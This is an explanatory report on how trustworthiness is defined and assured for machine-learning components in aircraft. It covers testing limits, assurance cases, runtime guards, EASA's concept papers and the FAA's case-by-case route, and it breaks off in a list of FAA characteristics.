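# Trustworthiness of machine-learning systems in aviation and what additional assurance layers add

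## What trustworthiness means and why trained models need more than testing

In machine learning, engineers supply examples and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers in a software model until its outputs fit the examples. Aircraft makers and researchers have tried or proposed it for measuring fuel, monitoring equipment health, avoiding collisions, inspecting parts for defects and finding the runway in a camera image. Certification is the main obstacle, because regulators approve aircraft software largely on evidence that every part of it traces back to a written requirement, and nobody writes down the rules that a trained model follows.

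Engineers who want to fly such a model need other reasons to rely on it, so they usually add layers of assurance. Assurance is the planned activity that gives justified confidence that a system meets its requirements and is acceptably safe. A layer may be a second analysis by a different method, a monitor that runs during the flight, a simpler backup system or an outside reviewer. Whether assurance makes a model trustworthy depends partly on what "trustworthy" means, and writers on AI use the word in at least two ways.

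### Justified reliance and lists of properties

Trust is a person's attitude, and people can hold it for bad reasons or for none. A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for a stated task, and showing this takes evidence that others can check. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes the two and defines trust as accepted dependence. One system depends on another to the extent that the other's failures would affect it, and trust is dependence judged to be acceptable. That judgement may be written into a contract, or it may be unthinking, or even unwilling when there is no alternative. The paper also proposes, as a rough measure, that the less a design provides for tolerating a component's failures, the more trust it places in the component. By this measure, an aircraft with one fuel gauge and no low-fuel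 warning places total trust in the gauge, even if the pilot doubts it.

Whether the gauge deserves that is a separate matter, which Avižienis and colleagues called dependability, the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Since every system fails now and then, they added a second definition with a usable criterion: the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They compared dependability with trustworthiness and found the two essentially equivalent. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, belongs to the same family. It defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", and verifiability includes measurement and objective evidence. (Stakeholders can of course expect the wrong things, or too little, and then a system could meet the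 ISO/IEC definition and still hurt people.)

Policy documents on AI mostly do something else, which is to list properties. An expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), under which trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The IT Law Wiki, which summarises the guidelines, gives the rule for combining these: each is necessary and none is sufficient. The group then set out seven requirements:

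- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The US standards agency NIST also lists seven properties in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). A trustworthy system gives valid and reliable results, does not endanger people, withstands attacks and unexpected events, has makers who are open about it and accountable for what it does, lets users learn how and why it reached an output, protects their privacy, and treats people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the rest. It also warns that the properties can conflict, since a more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and that the right balance depends on the values at stake.

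The two families borrow from each other. ISO/IEC attached fifteen characteristics to its definition as examples, noting that the relevant ones vary by product and sector, and NIST took its wording for reliability, accuracy and safety from ISO/IEC. But a list of things people value can change with politics. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which contains the seven characteristics, is under revision, and a White House plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Separately, Sheh and Stanley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), a NIST concept note, moves the list closer to safety engineering. It outlines a version for critical infrastructure with more attention to deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation.

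The definitions can lead to very different judgments of the same system. Suppose a small neural network estimates the fuel in a tank from six sensor readings. Its engineers have shown, for every permitted combination of readings, that the estimate never exceeds the true quantity by more than 2%, and an independent laboratory has repeated the analysis. Nobody can explain why a given set of readings produces 4,210 kilograms and not 4,190, and the supplier keeps the training data secret. People have good grounds to rely on this network for this task, even though it does badly on transparency and explanation in both lists.

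Suppose a rival supplier publishes its data, logs every design decision, attaches a plain-language explanation to each estimate and lets the crew override it. Tests show that one in ten thousand of the rival network's readings is badly wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which one it will be. Nobody could justify flying with this network as the only gauge, even though it would score well on most of the criteria in both lists.

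NIST has a reply to this. Reliability comes first on its list, few settings call for all seven characteristics, and a system's trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". That is fair, but NIST leaves the thresholds to human judgement, so "reliable" arrives with no number attached. Civil aviation has a number, and a large body of practice for meeting it. (EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, draws on both families in the building blocks of its own AI guidance.)

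### How ordinary aircraft software earns approval

Aircraft engineers give each function, and each item of software or hardware behind it, a development assurance level from A to E based on the harm its failure could cause. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, meaning it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Level B covers hazardous failures, C major ones, D minor ones, and E those with no effect on safety. The level determines how rigorous the development work has to be. It is not a measured failure rate, though people often treat it as one. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put levels C and D at roughly 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, but call such allocations speculative.

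Regulators also set a numerical target for catastrophic failures, which should be so rare that none is expected in the combined working life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby reconstruct this target from the number of flights a modern type makes, between 10⁸ and 10⁹, and their average length of about 90 minutes. These figures imply a limit of about one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight hours. Regulators also require aircraft to be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

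DO-178C, the industry's guidance for airborne software, relies on tracing rather than on measuring such a rate in the software. As Goodloe of NASA describes the process in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, engineers start with requirements and a safety analysis, then refine them into a specification, a design and finally code, showing at each step where every new item comes from. A reviewer can follow the trace down to confirm that each requirement has code and a test, and back up to confirm that each piece of code has a reason to exist. Conservative coding rules, such as bans on recursion and on allocating memory during flight, keep the program predictable enough for this to work.

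Testers write tests from the requirements, then check those tests by measuring which parts of the code they ran, known as structural coverage. Code that never ran is suspicious, because either a requirement is missing or the program can do something nobody asked for. The most critical software has to reach modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For example, suppose an alarm sounds if the landing gear is up and the height is below 500 feet. The tests must make each condition true and false, make the alarm both sound and stay silent, and show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough, one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

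### Why tracing and coverage fail on a neural network

In ordinary verification, as Goodloe describes it, a program that starts in a state meeting the initial conditions ψ must end in a state meeting the requirements φ. This requires a φ precise enough to check, which he calls an actionable specification. Such a specification is easy to write for an alarm, but for a model that recognises birds in photographs, he asks what could specify a hummingbird other than many gigabytes of pictures. Engineers use machine learning for perception largely because they do not know how to write that specification, so they can hardly trace the trained model back to one.

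Code coverage is also a poor measure of how well a neural network has been tested, because the code has almost no branches. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds them up and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The code for this is a few loops, so one input runs practically every line and a handful of inputs will satisfy MC/DC. The same tests would achieve just as much coverage if the weights were random. Researchers have tried counting neurons instead of lines, choosing test inputs until every neuron has activated at least once, but Goodloe concludes that such coverage is easy to reach and not very meaningful.

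Cofer (2023), of the avionics company Collins Aerospace, makes the same complaint in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A model's layers, neurons, weights and lines of code do not represent design choices traceable to particular requirements. Coverage can expose a missing requirement in an ordinary program, but it cannot detect missing data, the corresponding defect in a trained model.

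Cofer also gives an example of a fault that can go unnoticed. He and colleagues analysed a Boeing collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a tool that proves or refutes precise statements about a network's behaviour. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that is flying in the same direction and is dangerously close (less than 2,750 metres away). They also had to write down a statement about oncoming intruders before they could find that the aircraft did not turn away from one at the minimum distance.

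For perception, few such statements exist. The most popular is local robustness, which requires every input within a small distance δ of an input x₀ to get the same classification as x₀. It suits verification tools because they can check it without knowing the correct classification, but for the same reason a network can satisfy it and still misclassify x₀. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the property people really care about is accurate perception, not robustness, and that the techniques that guarantee robustness have scaled only to relatively simple systems.

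This applies more strongly to some networks than to others. Cofer sorts the applications by complexity and criticality. He suggests that at level D, engineers could treat a model as a black box and test it against its requirements, with some added documentation of its data and intended operating conditions. He thinks a network with a few numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum, could be approved up to level A, because formal proof or extremely dense testing can cover the whole input space. The fuel network belongs in that class, unlike networks that process camera images. In 2023, Cofer expected large vision models to remain a problem wherever the highest levels of assurance apply.

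### Why more testing does not close the gap

If nobody can read the model, the obvious alternative is to run it for a very long time and count the failures. The trouble is how long. Assume a constant failure rate λ per hour, so that the chance of seeing no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, the test must be long enough that a system with exactly that rate would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time:

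e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

That is roughly 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 340 years, and a single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing cannot establish failure rates this low, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Faster computers help only if the simulation is faithful enough to stand in for real flight, which also has to be established.

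Bloomfield and Rushby use a less demanding version and reach much the same result. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of getting through another n hours are about even. A flat prior over the failure rate gives exactly even odds, because the chance of surviving m more hours after n failure-free hours is then n/(n + m). Even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours therefore require 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years.

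For the test hours to be valid evidence, testers must also draw their cases at random from the way people will really use the system, so they have to know what that use will be. They need a reliable way to tell a correct output from a wrong one, which for a vision model means knowing the right answer for every image. The future also has to resemble the past. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these conditions demanding even at a target of 10⁻³.

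Regulators certify airliners, and the safety record supports their decisions, so most of their confidence must come from something besides testing. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute it to prior confidence, which comes from examining the design. Suppose that tracing, review and analysis leave an assessor 95% confident that the software contains no faults. After n hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 10n hours without one is then at least 96%, even under the worst possible assumption about the other 5%. With no information beyond the test result, that chance would be only 1 in 11.

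That makes a gradual introduction defensible. In the first year, with few aircraft in service, the assessor might need confidence over only 10⁵ hours, which takes about 10⁴ hours of testing. Each year of operation without failures then supports the next. Early passengers face a somewhat higher estimated risk than later ones, but that risk was already tolerable at the start. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car-safety researcher Philip Koopman rejects this step-by-step method when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. His objection applies to a large trained model because its developers can accumulate hours but, for the reasons above, have no comparable 95% confidence to begin with.

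### The assurance case

Engineers who cannot rely on a standard checklist have to argue explicitly that their system is fit for use. An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated setting. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. The top claim rests on subclaims, each subclaim rests on evidence or further subclaims, and every step needs a reason why the lower items are enough to establish the higher one. A short example for the fuel network might run as follows.

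- **Claim:** within the permitted range of temperature, pitch and bank, the network never over-reads the fuel by more than 2%.
- **Subclaim 1:** a geometric model of the tank is accurate to within 0.5%. The evidence is a set of measurements on a tilting rig, with the fuel weighed in and out.
- **Subclaim 2:** the network never exceeds the geometric model by more than 1.3%. The evidence is the output of a verification tool that covers the whole range of readings.
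- **Subclaim 3:** the flight computer reproduces the trained network's estimates to within 0.1%. The evidence is a comparison on the real hardware.
- **Argument:** the three errors compound to about 1.9%, so if the subclaims hold, the claim holds.

The arithmetic is correct, but a reviewer could still object, for example, that the rig engineers used only one type of fuel and that another type would shift the sensor readings. Such an objection is called a defeater, a reason to doubt a step of the case. The engineers can answer it with more measurements, narrow the claim to the fuel they tested, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a strong case should be indefeasible, meaning that no remaining defeater would overturn its main claim. Some cases, such as those for nuclear protection software, add further lines of argument for the same claim, known as legs.

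Writing the case down gives a reviewer something to challenge, though it does not make the case true. In this example, the reviewer challenged the tank measurements rather than the neural network.

### Layers that add evidence and layers that act

Suppose the supplier wants to strengthen the fuel gauge. It could pay a second laboratory to repeat the error analysis with different tools. It could also fit a float switch low in the tank that lights a warning lamp, whatever the network's estimate. People call both extra layers of safety, but they do different things.

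The laboratory's report is an evidence layer, meaning separately produced evidence or review that supports a claim which already had some support. If the laboratory finds no error, the gauge is no more accurate than before, but people have better grounds for flying with it. The report reduces risk only if it reveals a fault that somebody then fixes, or leads somebody to decide not to fly. The float switch is a protective layer, a separate part of the system in use that detects, limits or replaces a faulty output. It changes what happens when the network is wrong. But the switch can also fail, and crews will soon ignore a lamp that comes on for no reason, so the supplier needs evidence about the switch as well.

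*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and vehicles that run on learned models, divides the work along similar lines. It separates the model from an evidence layer for justifying claims, a system layer for hardware safeguards and fallbacks, and a deployment layer for run-time monitoring and human intervention. The survey treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system, since a good model with bad sensors is still dangerous. On that view, the fuel network can be judged trustworthy or untrustworthy only together with the gauge, the lamp, the crew's procedures and the evidence behind them.

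Layers of either kind can fail together. If the second laboratory works from the same rig measurements, it will have the same blind spot about fuel types. If ice in the tank disturbs the sensors and also jams the float, the lamp will stay dark when it is needed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it means that we can't simply multiply the two failure rates. Two systems that each fail once in 10⁴ demands would fail together once in 10⁸ if their failures were independent, but Bloomfield and Rushby call that calculation simplistic. Nobody can confirm independence at that level by observation, for the same reason that nobody can test for 10⁻⁹, and there is no strong reason to assume it, since some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They do think that diverse components are usually better than a single one, but it is hard to show how much a particular pair gains.

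### Assuring the model or guarding it

A developer with limited time has to choose between making the learned component itself worthy of trust and building safeguards around it so that less depends on it. Bloomfield and Rushby call these the trustworthiness perspective and the dependability perspective, though they concede that the labels are awkward because their field uses the two words as synonyms. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers carefully train, fine-tune, examine, test and restrict the model, then claim credit for its good behaviour in the assurance case. Under the dependability perspective, they claim as little credit for the model as they can. They surround it with simpler components, called guards, that check its behaviour during operation and step in when a check fails. They focus their assurance work on these guards.

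Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guarding because, they argue, nobody understands the inside of a trained model well enough to show that it contains few faults. They also complain that people on the other side often fail to assess realistically the possible harms or how much confidence those harms require. But they present the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, and Cofer's small networks give that view some support. Claiming credit for the model itself looks reasonable when engineers can prove an error bound over every possible input. The case for guarding is stronger for larger networks and those that take images as input.

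Guarding works best where safety depends only on something that conventional equipment can measure. For example, an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a set volume of airspace. A learned system can then fly it in any manner, while an ordinary navigation unit tracks its position and an ordinary guidance system takes over if it is about to leave. The assurance case needs only weak assumptions about the learned system. Sometimes a change in how a vehicle is operated makes such a guard possible, as when a driverless shuttle runs on its own fenced track and no longer has to recognise pedestrians.

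Many guards, however, depend on accurate information about their surroundings. A guard on a self-driving car can compare each planned manoeuvre with a map of the surrounding vehicles and people, using conventional software of the highest quality. But machine learning produces that map from cameras and other sensors. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the map will too, and even a flawless guard will approve the manoeuvre. Goodloe describes the same obstacle in terms of specifications, noting that a monitor can check whether an aircraft is inside a boundary but not whether a classifier was right to report a bluebird.

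Bloomfield and Rushby consider two kinds of guard and find problems with both. The first uses no machine learning, such as simple obstacle detection tied to emergency braking. Engineers can assure it, but it is crude. Forward collisions are only one kind of accident (a US government study of 5.9 million crashes used 37 categories), and a vehicle that braked hard at every cardboard box would be intolerable to ride in. Emergency braking also requires a vehicle that can safely stop, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. The second kind of guard has its own learned perception system, with different sensors or different training data. It intervenes earlier and more gently, but again raises the question of whether both systems will miss the same thing.

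Their preferred design combines the two. A learned main system performs the task, a second layer with diverse learned perception catches most of its mistakes, and a crude conventional backup handles dangers that get past both. The safety claim rests on the backup alone, so the learned layers only have to be good enough to keep it from acting too often. They also suggest a set of backups, each suited to a narrow range of conditions, with a detector to choose between them. Both designs need a conventional backup that can recognise the danger in time. Without one, the best architecture they compare uses diverse perception systems that feed a single shared map, and they rate it as weakly assured.

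## The European framework for AI trustworthiness and the American case-by-case route

A company with good reasons to rely on its trained model still has to persuade a regulator to accept them. EASA is writing a general framework first and fitting applications into it, while its American counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is working out what evidence it needs for one application at a time and leaving general rules for later. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer call the European approach top-down and the American one bottom-up. The three engineers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have to satisfy both regulators.

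### EASA's four building blocks

EASA sets out its framework in concept papers. These are not binding, but applicants can use them to see what the agency will probably ask for, and EASA can apply their contents to a particular project through a special condition. Issue 02, from March 2024, is 283 pages long and divides the work into four building blocks.

Every applicant must first complete the full trustworthiness analysis. The applicant identifies who will use the system, what they will use it for, and how tasks are divided between person and machine, then assesses safety, security and ethics. Aviation already requires safety and security assessments, and EASA adds guidance on how machine learning affects them. The ethics assessment uses a list of questions based on the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group, so applicants have to consider fairness and environmental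 effects as well as wrong outputs.

The second block, AI assurance, covers the model. Its largest part is learning assurance, EASA's term for the checks on data, training and the trained model. The block also includes explanations for engineers and accident investigators, and the recording of data in service to monitor the system and, after an incident, reconstruct what it did.

The third block, human factors, is about the people who use the system in operation. A pilot needs a shorter explanation than an engineer does, and needs it at the right moment. This block also covers how people and machines divide work. In one of EASA's examples, a pilot and an AI system descend an aircraft together. The system manages the speed, while the pilot handles attitude and trim and does not touch the throttles.

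EASA also grades applications by how much authority the machine has. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. A Level 3 system has full authority, with a person monitoring it remotely or nobody involved. These levels are separate from the development assurance levels A to E, which depend on the severity of potential harm. A Level 1 system that only gives advice could still need a high assurance level if bad advice could lead a crew into serious danger.

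The fourth block, safety risk mitigation, covers residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the planned work. EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective for assurance and human factors, so they may have to deal with the remaining risk in another way. For example, if the supplier of the fuel network could not get good evidence for steep bank angles, it might fit the float switch and warning lamp. EASA devotes two pages to this block, compared with nearly forty on learning assurance.

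In EASA's scheme, protective layers compensate for insufficient evidence about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby would start with the guards instead. An applicant who starts with the model, as EASA does, may do a great deal of work on it even where a simple guard could support most of the claim. But EASA's approach also works for functions that have no simple guard, such as recognising a runway in a camera image.

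### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Issue 02 defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting system must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle data it has not seen before, and remain robust.

EASA applies this to what it calls an AI/ML constituent, a bounded group of hardware and software that contains at least one trained model and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The constituent is one level below the system and one level above individual software and hardware items. Engineers can therefore treat the model and its surrounding code as a unit, with its own requirements and tests.

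Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to design and code, then up the right side, testing each stage against the one opposite. The W-shaped process puts a V for learning in front of a V for implementation. With the fuel network it would go roughly like this:

1. The engineers write the requirements for the constituent, such as never over-reading the fuel by more than 2%. They also define the conditions in which it has to work.
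2. They decide what the data must cover and how accurate it must be. They collect measurements, divide them into sets for training, tuning and final testing, and check each set against those decisions.
3. They choose a type of network and a measure of its performance, then train it. They keep records of the data, tools and settings, so that an auditor can find out how this version came about.
4. They test the trained network on data that played no part in training, estimate how much worse it might do on new data, and check that small disturbances in the readings do not cause large changes in the estimate. This completes the first V.
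5. They convert the network into a form that runs on the flight computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it. The resulting software and hardware go through the ordinary standards, including DO-178C.
6. They test the network again on the real equipment, first against the requirements of the constituent and then as part of the fuel system.

The conversion in the fifth step needs care because training usually takes place on powerful computers with software that nobody would put in an aircraft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers cannot confirm that the flying version matches the trained one by examining individual items. They have to compare the two after integration. (The third subclaim in the fuel network's assurance case rested on such a comparison.)

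EASA has a similar concern about the training tools. An applicant who wants credit for a training process that reliably produces safe models must qualify the tools by showing that they are reliable for that purpose. EASA prefers applicants to depend as little as possible on the training environment and to focus on the frozen model it produces.

The hardest objective is in the fourth step. EASA wants a quantified bound on generalisation, a limit on how badly a model that did well in testing could do in use. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a simple one. Suppose the testers draw n cases independently from the conditions the network will really meet, and it gets a fraction ê of them wrong. With confidence 1 − δ, its true error rate e is then limited by

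e ≤ ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin added to the measured error is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million cases. Other formulas give a smaller margin when error rates are low, but they also assume that the test cases represent actual use. If the testers never sampled icy mornings, the bound does not apply to those conditions, however many cases they tested.

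EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), on how applicants could meet objectives like this. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out. According to EASA, the project aimed to identify concrete ways of complying with learning assurance. MLEAP studied generalisation, robustness, and whether data are complete and representative.

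### The operational design domain as a substitute for tracing

Aircraft engineers have always recorded the conditions in which a product must work. For AI, EASA wants them to do this more formally and at two levels. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) describes those for the constituent in finer detail. For the fuel gauge, the operational domain might state the altitudes and temperatures at which the aircraft flies. The ODD would add the range of each of the six sensor readings, the combinations of pitch and bank, and the density of the fuel.

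Engineers then use the ODD to decide what data to collect and what the tests should cover, and to identify inputs in flight that fall outside the conditions they planned for. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the two domains and the description of how people will operate the system as central to learning assurance.

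This partly replaces the trace from requirement to code. A reviewer cannot trace a particular weight in the fuel network to a requirement, but can check whether a given reading lay inside the ODD and whether the training and test data covered that part of it. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on the latest concept paper, EASA now calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability.

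They are weaker evidence than a complete trace, which lets a reviewer see why the program does what it does. The ODD only establishes that the model was working in conditions its makers had considered, and it depends on people thinking of the right conditions. In the fuel example, a reviewer noticed that the rig engineers had used only one type of fuel. Anyone comparing the data with an ODD that listed three types would have seen the gap. But if nobody had thought to list fuel types, the data would have matched the ODD despite the gap.

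### What EASA will not accept yet

Issue 02 restricts what applicants can propose while experience is limited. For supervised learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers, EASA will not at first accept a constituent with any item at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which they do not, it will accept only level D, partly because methods for bounding generalisation are less mature. The model must finish learning before approval and stay frozen afterwards. Issue 02 does not cover Level 3 applications or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

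The cap on levels A and B depends on the harm a failure could cause, regardless of the kind of network. Issue 02 excludes small numerical networks from these levels, just as it excludes networks that process camera images, although Cofer would allow the small ones up to level A. EASA cites limited operating experience and the lack of a settled way to meet some of the objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

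For now, EASA also does not let items inside a constituent be developed to a lower assurance level, although aircraft engineers can ordinarily do this for an item if an independent one backs it up. A supplier that put two fuel networks in one constituent to check each other would have to develop both to the full level. That seems a sensible default because it is hard to show that two networks fail independently. But it means that adding a learned layer inside the constituent does not reduce the assurance work, even if it makes the aircraft safer.

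EASA does give credit for independent checking when approved organisations use AI tools in their own work. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, they should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk.

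### From concept papers to European rules

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules on AI must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA is doing this through rulemaking task RMT.0742.

The first result was a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, acceptable means of compliance and guidance. EASA says the proposal should support AI in the aviation domains covered by Article 108 and provide a framework for extending AI to others. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists the proposal's main areas as AI assurance, human factors and ethics, with data-driven systems in scope. EASA also hopes to encourage "controlled experimentation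 with AI in lower-risk areas". The proposal covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work alongside them.

The European framework is still a proposal. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026, which will apply the general specifications to individual parts of aviation, but AVweb described it as still to come. Until then, applicants have a general framework without specific rules for their kind of product.

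On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers Level 3, including operations in which the human user is absent. EASA (2026) calls this issue the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

Mefby's essay attributes two further ideas to Proposed Issue 03 that would change the role of extra layers. The first is delegated oversight, in which an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do. The second is an allowance for net safety benefit, under which EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably made operations safer overall. The allowance would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or lower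 the level below a set floor, and an EASA board would decide each case.

EASA's two shorter accounts of its work in 2026 do not confirm either idea. Its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions remote or absent users, but no system that would stand in for them. The September conference paper says that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit but that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and it does not mention a reduced level. Both ideas therefore rest on the essay's reading of a consultation draft that EASA may still change.

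If the essay is right, delegated oversight would make a protective layer central to the European framework. Like any protective layer, the overseer would need its own assurance, and it might miss the same problems as the system it monitored.

The argument for the second idea is that a warning system that prevents most runway overruns is worth having even if it is imperfect, and demanding the highest standard of evidence could keep it out of aircraft altogether. But a lower assurance level means less evidence that the system works, so lowering it because of an expected benefit also weakens the grounds for expecting that benefit, unless the evidence comes from somewhere else. According to the essay, EASA would let applicants gather some of that evidence in "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to collect data.

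### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA started a little later than EASA and has published much less. Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, dates the effort to 2022, when an advisory committee recommended that the agency begin work on AI assurance. The FAA appointed a chief scientific adviser on machine learning that June and started writing its roadmap in May 2023. The 31-page document came out in 2024. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, noted that it contains no timetable, whereas EASA's roadmap anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050. Both agencies intended to update their roadmaps, but the FAA does not appear to have published a second version.

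Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the roadmap's seven guiding principles. Applicants should work within the existing safety system and use new methods only where the old ones are clearly insufficient. They should start with narrow functions that can do little harm, and try them where risk is lower, for instance in experimental aircraft or cargo operations. The FAA also wants strong safety assurance for any AI it accepts, preferably with a gain in safety or efficiency, and it looks to industry committees to write detailed standards.

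Another principle is that AI should not be treated as a person, and that designers and developers are responsible for meeting requirements. In FAA's *REDAC Response FY2027 Guidance* (2025), an advisory subcommittee asks for clarification. It agrees that AI is a tool, but says that future systems might produce novel solutions or negotiate with pilots, and recommends more attention to how people would work with them. The two positions are compatible, since a designer can be responsible for a system that people find hard to work with.

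The remaining principle distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps adapting in service. The FAA will start with learned AI. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the agency worries a system that keeps adapting could get worse and weaken the safety case behind its approval. Frequent updates to fixed models are also difficult, because every new version needs its own assurance. Data from service can reveal defects quickly, but the speed of the assurance work limits how fast developers can release a correction.

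### Recommended Cruise Level

When existing rules do not clearly cover what an applicant proposes, the FAA can write an issue paper. In this project-specific document, the agency and the applicant record the difficulty and agree on how the applicant will show compliance. The best-documented example for machine learning is Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests an aircraft's best cruising altitude.

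Collins already had a conventional algorithm for calculating that altitude, but it needed a lot of computing, and Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The function only advises the pilot, who decides whether to follow the suggestion, so Collins and the FAA placed it at level D. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins said at a conference panel that "it wasn't a new capability" and that the goal was to test the certification path itself. Collins worked directly with the FAA for over a year.

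Collins began with a white paper in three parts. The first described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The second explained where the training data came from and how Collins selected them and trained the network. The third gave the results of testing the trained network against its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

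Collins's network was only one part of a larger piece of software, but it still had to meet the same standard as conventional software at its assurance level. EASA also refuses to reduce assurance levels inside a constituent, although it and the FAA reached this position in different ways.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify novel machine learning if applicants supply enough evidence. That is fair for this case, but the case was about as easy as they come. The conventional algorithm can presumably supply a correct answer for as many test inputs as anyone wants, which nobody can do for a camera that has to find a runway. The pilot is a second check, and a poor suggestion would normally waste fuel rather than endanger the aircraft. Level D is also where Cofer thought ordinary testing with some extra documentation would be enough. An approved issue paper, moreover,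 settles what evidence will count. It is not itself a certificate for equipment in service. (Both accounts come from people at Collins, as Cofer works there too.)

Ford concludes more broadly that engineers do not need to reinvent assurance, because they can verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety. Ford also notes that a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input. This makes tests repeatable, though the network can also be consistently wrong. The FAA, however, writes in *Technical Discipline*, its description of the chief adviser's work, that assurance of machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". This disagreement mattered little for the Collins network because the network was so simple.

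Each issue paper applies to only one project, so the next applicant may not know what the FAA will accept. Congress is considering an aircraft certification bill that would make the agency publish a plan for its issue-paper process and set expected times for the main steps. The bill has no provisions specific to AI, according to AVweb's *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill*.

### A common standard, and the FAA's objection to it

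For ordinary software, the two regulators avoid most of this trouble because the FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C, a document written by an international committee, as a way to comply with their rules. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been trying to produce an equivalent for machine learning. The draft is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

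The draft uses the same main ideas as EASA's guidance, including the W-shaped process, learning assurance and a machine-learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a first edition limited to supervised models that stay fixed after training, at level C or below. That edition leaves out information security and human factors. Committee members could not agree on initial guidance for levels A and B.

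The FAA has a more basic concern. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it thinks the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the model that will actually fly. In meetings with industry, the agency has set out six characteristics that it would rather see applicants specify and measure:

- precision, or how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data
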